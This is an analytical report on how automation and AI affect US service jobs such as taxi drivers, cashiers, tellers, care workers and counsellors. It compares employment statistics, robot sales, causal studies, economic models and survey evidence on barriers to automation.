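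Counselling is still growing. The United States had about 480,000 mental health and addiction counsellors in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 17% more jobs by 2034. Median pay was about $59,000. So many people are unable to find a therapist that chatbots could take on a great deal of work before counsellors run short of clients. People who answer text-based support lines or write feedback for online courses are more likely to lose work first.

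The bureau expected the number of school teachers to fall by about 2% over the same decade, mainly because there would be fewer children. It projected a 3% fall for childcare workers, of whom there were about a million. Childcare is not cheap despite their low pay, because four families have to cover the full wage of a worker who can look after only four babies.

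## How fast service jobs have been displaced

About 40 years passed between the first American cash machines and a lasting fall in the number of bank tellers. Robotaxis cut taxi drivers' income in Wuhan within a few years. The table puts the main service jobs on one time scale. The last two columns compare 2016 with 2024 or 2025 unless marked otherwise. Their figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and pay is adjusted for inflation.

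| Job | First commercial use of machines | Machines' share of the work now | Change in jobs | Change in real pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi and ride-hailing drivers | 2020 (nobody at the wheel) | 15–16% of spending in three US cities; about 1% nationally | No good data | No good data |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 2025 | Far below 0.1% | +19% | +6% |
| App couriers | About 2018 | No good data | No good data | No good data |
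| Waiters | By 2017 (ordering kiosks) | No good data | −12% | No good data, because of tips |
| Bank tellers | About 1970 | No good data | −33% | +18% |
| Cashiers | 1980s | About 38% of grocery lanes | −13% | +22% |
| Home health and personal care aides | By 2013, in Japan | Close to zero in US homes | +47% | +15% (2018–24) |
| Janitors | 2002 (home vacuums) | No good data | Little change | +14% |
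| Mental health counsellors | About 2017 (chatbots) | No good data | +24% (2022–24) | No consistent series |
| School teachers | No clear date | No good data | Little change | Down |
| Childcare workers | None for physical care | Close to zero | −17% | +23% |

The national figure for taxis assumes that each of Waymo's 4,000 cars does the work of three drivers.

Official statistics are weakest for taxi driving, where automation has gone furthest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs* puts the number of taxi and ride-hailing drivers at 204,200 in 2025, whereas Kaplan and colleagues put taxi and ride-hailing jobs at more than 830,000. About 86% of the drivers in the official count are self-employed, and the bureau's pay figures exclude them.

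### Reading the job and pay figures

A fall in employment does not prove that automation caused it. Childcare lost about a sixth of its workers in nine years, although no machine can look after a toddler. Employment can also grow while machines take over part of the work, as it did for bank tellers until about 2010.

Pay is an even weaker guide to displacement. Tellers' pay rose by 18% after inflation while a third of their jobs disappeared, and school teachers' pay fell behind inflation although AI had replaced hardly any of them. Median pay for all American workers rose by about 3% after inflation between 2017 and 2025. *The Unexpected Compression* (Autor, Dube and McGrew, 2023) attributes much of the rise in low pay after the pandemic to employers competing harder for workers. The remaining tellers may also do harder, better-paid work than those who left, which would raise the median even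 if nobody got a raise.

### Sales of service robots

Robot makers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than in 2024, according to an annual survey by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. LiveNews.co.nz published the federation's announcement as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Transport and logistics robots made up 117,500 of the sales, or 47%. Hospitality robots came second, but most of them guide visitors, give information or let someone attend from a distance, so few do the work of a waiter or cook. Cleaning robots came third, and most of them clean floors.

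Makers also sold 8,400 surgical robots, 57% more than the year before, and 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly for household tasks. Factories are still the larger market for expensive machines. They installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and had 5 million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. American buyers installed 38,000 of these, including 13,500 in the car industry (International Federation of Robotics, *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth*, 2026).

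*World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, 2026) reports that the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted humanoid robots for the first time in its 2026 edition. The IFR found about 7,000 sales in 2025, while Modern Robotics estimated 16,500 shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Sales have grown quickly, but the figures also differ in scope, because the IFR counted only robots taller than 140 centimetres and left out those intended for research or entertainment.

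The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) warns against comparing editions of its robot sales figures, because a different set of companies replies each year. It counted more than 205,000 professional robots sold in 2023. A year later, its *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* put 2024 sales at almost 200,000 and described this as a 9% increase. For consumer robots, the IFR first put 2024 sales at close to 20 million, but its latest figure implies about 25 million. The latest edition draws on 238 suppliers, and the IFR does not scale their sales up to the whole industry.

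Even a perfect count of robot sales would be a poor measure of displacement, because it would not show how many hours each robot works, how often a person controls it remotely or whether the buyer employs fewer people. It would also leave out ordering kiosks, self-checkouts and banking apps, which have taken over more service work than robots have.

Surveys of buyers avoid some of these problems. The US Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey asked more than 300,000 firms about their use of technology in 2016–18. Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues report in *Automation and the Workforce* (2022) that about 2% of firms used robots, but those firms employed about 16% of workers because large firms were much more likely to use them. Most of those workers may never have worked near a robot. The survey also predates public robotaxi services and most of the service robots now in use.

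### Causal studies of robots and jobs

The best-known estimate of robots' effect on employment comes from factories. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) covers 722 local labour markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007. It uses each area's mix of industries, and the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe, to predict how many robots the area would gain. Using European data makes the estimate less likely to reflect local booms or slumps that affected both robot purchases and employment.

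One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of Americans in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. The country lost roughly three jobs per robot. The area that received the robot lost about twice as many, because cheaper goods also benefited people elsewhere.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used a similar design but reached a different result for Germany. It found that each robot eliminated about two factory jobs, but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Robots' effect on total employment therefore depends on what other work is available.

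Causal studies of service work are few, and their findings conflict. Robotaxis reduced taxi drivers' daily income by about 11% in Wuhan, while Japanese nursing homes that bought robots employed more people, mostly on flexible contracts.

When a machine takes over nearly all of a service job, total employment can recover within a decade even if the workers who lost their jobs do not. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied American cities that introduced automatic telephone switching at different times between 1920 and 1940. The switching eliminated most of a city's operator jobs for young women. Operators who lost their jobs were far more likely than their peers to stop working for good or take lower-paid work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *See which jobs are most threatened by AI*. Younger women entering the workforce had no lasting fall in employment, because secretarial and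 restaurant work was growing.

### Why factory estimates may not apply

Restaurant robots usually take over only part of several jobs, and a robot that guides hotel guests to the lift does not do the work of three people. Multiplying the year's 250,000 professional service robots by three jobs each would therefore give a wrong estimate of 750,000 jobs lost.

Automating a nursing home is also less likely to destroy jobs in other regions than automating a factory. A factory that automates can take orders from factories far away, and their workers then lose jobs too. A nursing home in Ohio cannot take many residents from one in Texas, though competition between neighbouring providers can still destroy jobs.

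Other differences could make service automation worse for workers. In Germany, growth in services offset factory workers' losses, and Autor suspects that Americans who lost clerical and factory jobs also moved into service work. If machines took over driving, shop work and fast food at the same time, displaced workers would have fewer other jobs to move into. The studies of factory robots cannot measure this risk because service employers were still hiring.

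### Official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) covers the years from 2025 to 2035.

| Job or group | Projected change in jobs |
|---|---|
| Healthcare support, including home care aides | +13.3% |
| Taxi and ride-hailing drivers | +12% |
| Community and social service, including counsellors | +7.4% |
| Food preparation and serving | +4.4% |
| Transport and moving goods | +4.3% |
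| Cleaning and maintenance of buildings and grounds | +2.6% |
| Education and libraries | +1.4% |
| Childcare workers | −2.0% |
| Cashiers | −6.5% |
| Bank tellers | −13.2% |
| All jobs | +3.5% |

The country is projected to add 847,300 jobs for home health and personal care aides, about one-seventh of its total projected job growth, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). In food service, jobs for food preparation workers are projected to fall by 3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*.

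The projection for taxi drivers, which implies 23,500 more of them by 2035, is hard to reconcile with Waymo's plans. If each robotaxi does the work of three drivers, about 7,800 cars could do all the extra work, and Waymo plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026.

The bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It acknowledges that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster, and that it has no data on how AI might affect productivity in different industries. Its projections are therefore not evidence that change will be slow.

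### How earlier forecasts fared

The bureau has predicted the direction of change better than its size. It expected teller jobs to fall by 8% between 2016 and 2026, but they had already fallen by 33% by 2025. It later projected declines of 12% for 2018–28 and 17% for 2020–30 (Bureau of Labor Statistics). It expected cashier jobs to fall by about 1% between 2016 and 2026, but they had fallen by about 13% by 2025.

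The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also underestimated growth. It projected that the number of mental health and addiction counsellors would rise from 388,200 in 2022 to 459,600 in 2032. The count had already reached about 480,000 by 2024, though changes in how the bureau counts jobs may explain some of the increase.

Job projections can be far off for single occupations even when the total is nearly right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 167.6 million jobs for 2026, and the country had 170.3 million in 2025. An earlier forecast, in the bureau's *Employment by occupation*, was 163.5 million for 2020. That was far too high because of the pandemic, but employment had reached 162.8 million in 2019.

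Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities have a mixed record. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compares them with changes in employment between 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, while low-risk occupations did better than both. Telemarketing jobs fell by 51%, switchboard operator jobs by 47% and dishwashing jobs by 8%, but restaurant host jobs, which Frey and Osborne gave a 97% chance of automation, grew by 1%.

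The comparison is fragile. Broady and colleagues used only 70 occupations, chosen because they scored very high or very low on a measure of exposure to AI software, and weighted them equally regardless of size. The high-risk group included fashion and other models, whose numbers rose by 131%. Without them, the group's average loss would have been about 6%, the same as in the moderate group. Wages in high-risk jobs rose by 26%, but prices rose by about 23% over the same period, so most of that increase only offset inflation.

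### Where employers are cutting jobs because of AI

Reported losses from AI are concentrated in office work. Goldman Sachs thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald. That is nearly three times the number of teller jobs the country is projected to lose in ten years. AI may not be the main cause of the fall in customer service jobs, since companies also move call centres abroad.

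The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 752,100 by 2035, the largest drop of any group, and names AI as one of the reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that economists had found no measurable rise in overall U.S. unemployment due to AI, and that studies of young workers in exposed jobs had reached opposite conclusions.

Better AI will usually affect cleaners later than office workers, because a cleaning company needs a machine for every building.

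### The case for much faster change

Robots could become cheap much sooner than their price history suggests. In many industries, unit costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles, a pattern called a learning curve. If robots' costs fell by 20% per doubling, a 70% fall would take about 5.4 doublings (0.8^5.4 ≈ 0.3). Anthropic's figures imply that a fall of that size would make robots the cheaper choice for a tenth of work.

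How long this fall in cost takes depends on how fast production grows. The number of factory robots in use grew by 9% in 2025. If total production grew at that rate, it would double every eight years, and 5.4 doublings would take about 43 years, close to Anthropic's 40-year forecast. Humanoid shipments more than quadrupled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If total humanoid production doubled every year, the same fall in cost would take between five and six years. This faster growth is the main reason to doubt forecasts based on older robots, but it assumes that buyers will find enough useful work for humanoids, and cheaper motors will not make the robots useful for tasks they cannot do reliably, such as making a bed.

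AI could also speed up the research. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that advanced AI could first direct human workers to build more robots, and that robots could later build and run robot factories. Production could then grow far faster than in the past. Their argument depends on AI that can do most research and management, and on robots skilled enough to replace factory workers.

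China has the manufacturing capacity to test part of this. Nearly 80% of the professional service robots sold in 2023 came from the Asia-Pacific, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and almost all the humanoids shipped in late 2026 came from China. China's economic plan for 2026–30 puts robotics at the centre of its industrial policy (International Federation of Robotics, *Press Releases*).

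In April 2025, Elon Musk said he was confident that Tesla would make a million Optimus robots a year by 2030. He had wrongly predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, and its robotaxi service is still smaller than Waymo's.

### The case for slow change

The IFR is more cautious about humanoids, although its members would benefit from higher sales. Most humanoids still do specialised tasks and often need a person to control them. The federation lists safety standards, the cost of training and maintenance, and the lack of a strong business case as obstacles (LiveNews.co.nz). Werner Kraus of the Fraunhofer Institute, who chairs the IFR's service robot committee, says companies need a realistic view of what the technology can do, especially where expectations are very high.

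Rodney Brooks expects dexterity to be the main obstacle and thinks profitable humanoids are more than ten years away. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is cautious because employers have usually taken time to work out how to use a new technology, even when it improved quickly.

Existing equipment also delays automation. If a restaurant chain refits a tenth of its kitchens each year, it could install robots in only 40% of them between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, even if every refit included them. A chain could refit sooner, but it would have to throw away equipment that still works.

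The table shows what each side expects for 2030. In 2024, Goldman Sachs published its forecast of humanoid robot sales. The Anthropic figure is calculated from the study's past price trend.

| Source | Expectation for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Tesla makes a million humanoids a year |
| Davidson and Hadshar | No figure for 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs | More than 250,000 humanoids sold in the year, nearly all for industry |
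| Anthropic's price trend | Robots are about 11% cheaper, and are the better buy for less than 0.8% of work |
| Brooks | Humanoids with even minimal dexterity are not yet profitable |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | No figure for 2030; gradual change through 2035 |

Goldman's forecast now looks low. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of about 66,000, and would pass 250,000 in 2030 if they grew 40% a year. To reach a million by then, they would have to double every year. That million would be the whole industry's output, whereas Musk was talking about Tesla alone.

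Even a million working humanoids would be few compared with the 170 million jobs in the United States, and many would go to factories or to other countries. The larger effects on service workers by 2030 will probably come from machines already in commercial use. Robotaxis are the clearest example, because a company with permission to operate in a city can add cars without refitting its customers' buildings.

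## Why people still do the work: the reasons compared across the jobs

Several things can protect a job from automation at once. In a nursery, no robot can change a nappy, the law limits how many children each adult may look after, and many parents would object to a machine. Each protection can also disappear without the others. If a robot could change nappies, for example, the legal limit would still apply.

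### Machines cannot do the task

Hotel cleaning is one job people still do because machines cannot. Figure's robot still failed almost half the time at easy chores in unfamiliar homes, and scrubbing a bath or fitting a sheet takes far more dexterity. Washing and dressing a frail person is at least as hard.

Technical limits explain much less about why people still drive taxis. Robotaxis can handle ordinary traffic, yet people still do about 99% of the country's taxi work. Machines have also been able to do the main tasks of tellers and cashiers for decades, but those two jobs still employ more than 3.4 million Americans.

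Progress in robotics would weaken this protection, and past predictions about its limits have proved wrong. The economist Daniel Susskind notes in *What Will Remain for People to Do* that economists once expected machines to do routine tasks but not those that depend on judgment. Machines now do some of those too, partly because they don't have to work the way people do. Software can diagnose an ailment by comparing a photograph with thousands of others, without imitating a doctor's reasoning. Similarly, an automatic car wash doesn't need a hand that can hold a sponge, and a hotel could choose bedding that a clumsy robot can handle.

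### Machines cost too much

Some machines work but cost more than the people they would replace. The clearest example is in restaurant cooking. The robot Flippy can fry food, but renting it costs too much for a restaurant where frying fills only part of a shift.

Low pay is not always enough to protect a job from automation. Cashiers earn only about $16 an hour, but self-checkout can cost even less because customers scan their own shopping for free.

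Cheaper machines would remove this protection, and they could cut pay before they cut jobs. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, point out that the cost of a machine sets a ceiling on the wage for the same work. If a machine can do an hour of a cleaner's work for $20, a cleaner who earns $17 an hour is safe. If the machine's cost falls to $14, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than that for equally good work. The cleaner would then keep the job only by accepting $14 an hour, which a minimum wage of $16 would prohibit.

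### The leftover tasks still need a person

An employer may be unable to cut a job after automating one of its tasks, because too many others remain. Fast-food work is the best evidence for this explanation, because each worker does several different tasks in a shift.

Automation may even make the leftover tasks more valuable. The economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model in 1993 and named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Output in this model is the product of the quality *q* of every task, so one bad task spoils the whole:

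*Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ*

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the model to a worker who has a fixed amount of time and does each task better by spending longer on it. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the steps. A worker with *h* hours and productivity *a* divides the time equally among *n* tasks. If machines take over *k* of them at quality *θ*, the worker has more time for each of the rest, and output becomes

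*Y = θ^k × (ah / (n − k))^(n − k)*

A hypothetical waiter spends four hours carrying plates and four looking after guests. Each hour adds one point of quality to the task it is spent on. If a robot takes over the carrying, the waiter spends all eight hours with guests.

| Who carries the plates | Quality of carrying | Quality of attention to guests | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The waiter | 4 | 4 | 16 |
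| A robot a quarter as good | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| A robot half as good | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| A robot equally good | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| A robot 50% better | 6 | 8 | 48 |

Output rises as long as the robot is more than half as good as the waiter was. With the best robot, one more point of attention to guests adds 6 to output, compared with 4 before, so the human task becomes more valuable. This job would count as 50% automated on an exposure index that only counts tasks. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such indices overstate displacement when the tasks in a job depend on one another, and that workers' income can rise while machines take over some of their tasks.

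They also find that automation can come in jumps, because automating one task changes the return from automating the others. A firm may do nothing for years and then adopt several machines together. For example, a petrol station with one attendant would save the whole wage only after automating all of the attendant's tasks.

The model has two weaknesses as a guide to service jobs. Higher output in the example means better service, but diners may not pay twice as much for a more attentive waiter. The original worker also keeps the leftover tasks in the model, but a firm can give them to someone else. In the strongest counterexample, taxi driving, robotaxi companies gave the driver's other duties to technicians and remote assistants. Kaplan's group expects these jobs to be far fewer than the driving jobs they replace. Gans accepts in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that firms may split up a job once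 machines have taken over part of it.

Imas expects jobs with few tasks to be the most vulnerable to automation and gives long-haul trucking as an example, because other people often load and unload the truck. That description fits a driver who hauls sealed trailers between two large warehouses, but is much less accurate for one who has to keep checking the chains on a load of steel.

### Cheaper service raises demand

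If automation makes a service cheaper, customers may buy enough more of it to keep everyone employed. This happened with bank tellers until about 2010, because automation made branches cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. But a third of teller jobs then disappeared in nine years, once customers could bank by phone.

Gans discusses a hopeful version of this argument from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%, which will expand to fill the day. But if each unit of service takes a tenth of the labour, customers have to buy ten times as much to keep the same number of people at work. That might happen with legal advice, which many people cannot afford now, but it is hard to imagine with supermarket checkouts, since people would not buy ten times as many groceries.

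Demand for a service can also grow because other things have become cheaper. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that automation will leave people with more to spend on services whose value depends partly on a person providing them, such as teaching, care and hospitality. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three-quarters of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

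This makes growth in human services plausible as long as the gains from automation reach many households. If the gains go mainly to the owners of machines, most of the extra demand would have to come from a small group of rich customers. Imas accepts that workers' share of total income may fall.

### The law requires a person

Childcare has the strongest legal protection, because nurseries must meet staff ratios no matter what their equipment can do. Such protection can weaken quickly, as it did for truck drivers in California, which began permitting tests of driverless heavy trucks within months of lifting its ban.

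Liability can discourage automation where no law forbids it. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, had four language models score 2,087 work activities on whether AI could do them and how much harm an error could cause. Care work and physical trades in unpredictable places ranked as the most resistant. This result depends heavily on the scoring rule, which gave zero to any activity where a mistake could injure or kill someone, however capable the AI. The rule is too strict, since companies run robotaxis even though a driving error can kill. The four models were also small enough to run on two gaming graphics cards.

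Thirty-one experts checked the models' risk ratings. Where the models disagreed about an activity's risk, experts in law, ethics and management rated it 2.86 out of 5 on average, compared with the models' 2.51. People who may have to answer for a mistake seem to rate the risk higher, and they often decide whether a firm buys the machine.

Laws that require a human worker for safety would weaken if automated systems built a good safety record. Susskind thinks moral objections could last longer, because someone who believes that only a person should sentence another person will not change their mind when software becomes more accurate. But even a permanent law may protect few jobs if it only requires a person to check what AI produces.

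### Customers want a person

Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people keep because customers value a human doing it, even when a machine would be better and cheaper. Their examples include priests, judges and lawmakers. They argue that such jobs depend on three assumptions:

- customers can tell a person from a machine;
- they still prefer the person when the machine has an equal or better record;
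- they have enough income to pay for human work.

The first assumption is safe for a haircut or a bath but doubtful for counselling by text, where clients in one trial believed their human counsellors were AI.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tested the second assumption in 2025 with a survey of 2,357 US adults covering 940 occupations, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, first for AI as it is now and then for AI that does the job better than people and at lower cost. Participants supported automating 30% of occupations in the first case and 58% in the second.

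A further 12% stayed off-limits because people found automation morally repugnant however well it worked. On a scale from 1 to 7, the highest scores listed in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) were 5.91 for clergy and 5.86 for childcare workers. Family therapists, judges who hear administrative cases and athletes scored between 5.5 and 5.7, whereas file clerks scored 2.17. Cashier was among the jobs where people accepted more automation than AI could provide.

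The survey collected 23,570 ratings, about 25 per occupation, so small differences between jobs mean little. It also measured people's stated views of a job in general, and they may privately use AI for things they object to in principle, such as emotional advice. Still, some opposition may be hard to change. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most people did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial.

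People's willingness to pay is a better test of their preferences than their stated opinions. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the same short story, written by GPT-4. Half believed a human had written it, and the rest knew it was by AI. Halfway through, participants said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying text for it. A randomly chosen price then decided whether they paid and read on, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

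Participants rated the story lower when they knew AI had written it, but the average amount they would pay to finish it differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%. They were also willing to work for almost the same time to finish it. Even the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing showed no clear difference. But a story may be a poor guide to personal services, and readers already halfway through want to know how it ends.

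Imas reports a different result in an experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and the value of an AI-made print by 21%. People may therefore pay a larger premium for human work when they buy something for its rarity. Neither experiment tested a service that one person performs for another.

Commercial evidence is mixed too. Starbucks is hiring more baristas per shop after deciding that cutting staff and automating had been a mistake, which Imas sees as a sign that customers value human service. But Starbucks also brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats, so any improvement may not be due to the baristas alone. The clearest evidence against the human premium comes from taxis, where many passengers have paid more for a Waymo than for a car with a driver.

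Susskind doubts that customers will always prefer people. They weigh that preference against results, and few would insist on a human doctor if a machine were far more likely to find the disease. People may also come to prefer machines, as some taxi passengers already do. But chess became more popular after computers beat the best players, because spectators wanted to watch people compete. Susskind also thinks that someone who is dying may want a person who can feel their suffering, which no current AI can do.

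A lasting preference for human workers can still support few jobs. A handful of chess players can entertain millions. Childcare workers, mental health counsellors and home care aides hold about 5.8 million of the United States' 170 million jobs, or 3.4%. Including teachers, nurses and some restaurant staff would raise the share considerably. But Korinek and Juelfs warn that if too few nostalgic jobs survive, too many workers will compete for them and wages could fall below what a person needs to live on. The evidence supports a lasting human premium in emotional support and childcare, but it doesn't show that customers would pay enough to sustain mass employment.

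### SHRM's estimate of barriers to automation

SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, estimated in 2026 that 60.4% of US employment has at least one "nontechnical" barrier, meaning something that would prevent automation from fully replacing the worker even if the technology existed. In April it surveyed 14,245 workers and asked whether their own job had such a barrier. Those who said yes could choose from law, customers' preferences, cost and their employer's policies, or name something else.

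Customers' preferences were the most common barrier, affecting 62.7% of jobs that had a barrier, or about 38% of all employment. The equivalent figure in 2025 was about 47%. Attitudes may have changed, but the survey had also added employers' policies as an answer. The 2025 edition, SHRM's *Automation, Generative AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment*, had more than 20,000 respondents.

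SHRM also found that, by workers' estimates, 20% of jobs were already at least half automated. Only 5.1% of jobs, or about 7.9 million, were both at least half automated and free of barriers.

Workers are not well placed to judge what keeps their jobs from being automated. A cook may not know what a robot costs, and workers have an obvious reason to believe that their customers need them. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, yet layoffs and job postings in exposed occupations had not measurably responded to its spread. In SHRM's survey, computing jobs had the most barriers to automation (78.2%) and food service the fewest (49.6%). The order is surprising, and the gap between the two had more than doubled in a year.

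The method has other problems. SHRM had too few respondents in many occupations, so it filled the gaps with answers from people in similar jobs, and it had not yet published the details. It counts cost as a nontechnical barrier, although better technology can lower costs enough to remove that barrier. It leaves out the self-employed, and so most taxi drivers and app couriers. An employer who can't replace a worker completely may still be able to cut three jobs out of ten. The 60.4% is therefore best read as the share of jobs whose holders report a reason why a machine won't fully replace them.

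### Keeping the job but losing pay

A job can survive while the people in it become worse off. When machines displace workers, many look for other jobs that require little training. Suppose a city employs 1,000 care workers at $17 an hour, and 100 former cashiers want to join them. If employers hire 0.5% more people for each 1% fall in pay, wages would have to fall by about 20%, to $13.60, for all 100 to find jobs. If employers already had 100 vacancies at $17, pay would not need to fall.

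Autor suspected that displaced workers crowding into American service jobs held down wages there between 2000 and 2007. More recent figures show little sign of this. Pay for cashiers, janitors and childcare workers rose faster than prices between 2016 and 2025, when employers were competing hard for staff. Crowding becomes more likely if several large occupations shrink at the same time. It would probably affect cleaning and home care first, because a displaced driver can start those jobs within weeks but needs years of study to become a counsellor.

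Pay also depends on which tasks machines take, a point for which Gans cites work by David Autor and Neil Thompson. If machines take the easy tasks, fewer people can do what is left, and wages can rise while employment falls. If they take the tasks that need expertise, more people qualify, and wages can fall while employment rises. A school that leaves lessons to software and hires assistants to supervise the pupils would fit the second case.

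People could still have some work even if machines outperformed them at everything. Susskind explains this with the footballer Lionel Messi. If Messi were also the world's fastest knitter, he would still do better to play football and leave the knitting to others. Similarly, it could make sense to use scarce machines where their advantage is greatest and employ people elsewhere. But that work might not pay enough to live on.

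Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models a worker who finds a job less meaningful once a machine has shown that it can do the same work. The employer has to pay more to make up for the lost meaning if wages adjust fully, but the worker bears some of the loss if they adjust only partly.

### The reasons for each job

The ratings below are judgments about how much each reason protects the job in late 2026. "Unclear" means there is too little evidence to say.

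| Job | Machines cannot do it | Machines cost too much | Leftover tasks | Cheaper service raises demand | Law | Customers want a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drivers | Weak | Some | Weak | Some | Some | Weak |
| Long-haul truck drivers | Some | Strong | Some | Weak | Some | Weak |
| Couriers | Strong | Some | Strong | Unclear | Weak | Weak |
| Restaurant cooks | Some | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
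| Waiters | Strong | Some | Strong | Weak | Weak | Some |
| Bank tellers | Weak | Weak | Some | Strong until about 2010, weak since | Weak | Unclear |
| Cashiers | Weak | Weak | Some | Weak | Some | Weak |
| Care workers | Strong | Strong | Strong | Unclear | Unclear | Some |
| Cleaners | Strong | Strong | Some | Unclear | Weak | Weak |
| Counsellors | Some | Weak | Some | Unclear | Some | Strong |
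| School teachers | Some | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong | Some |
| Childcare workers | Strong | Unclear | Strong | Unclear | Strong | Strong |
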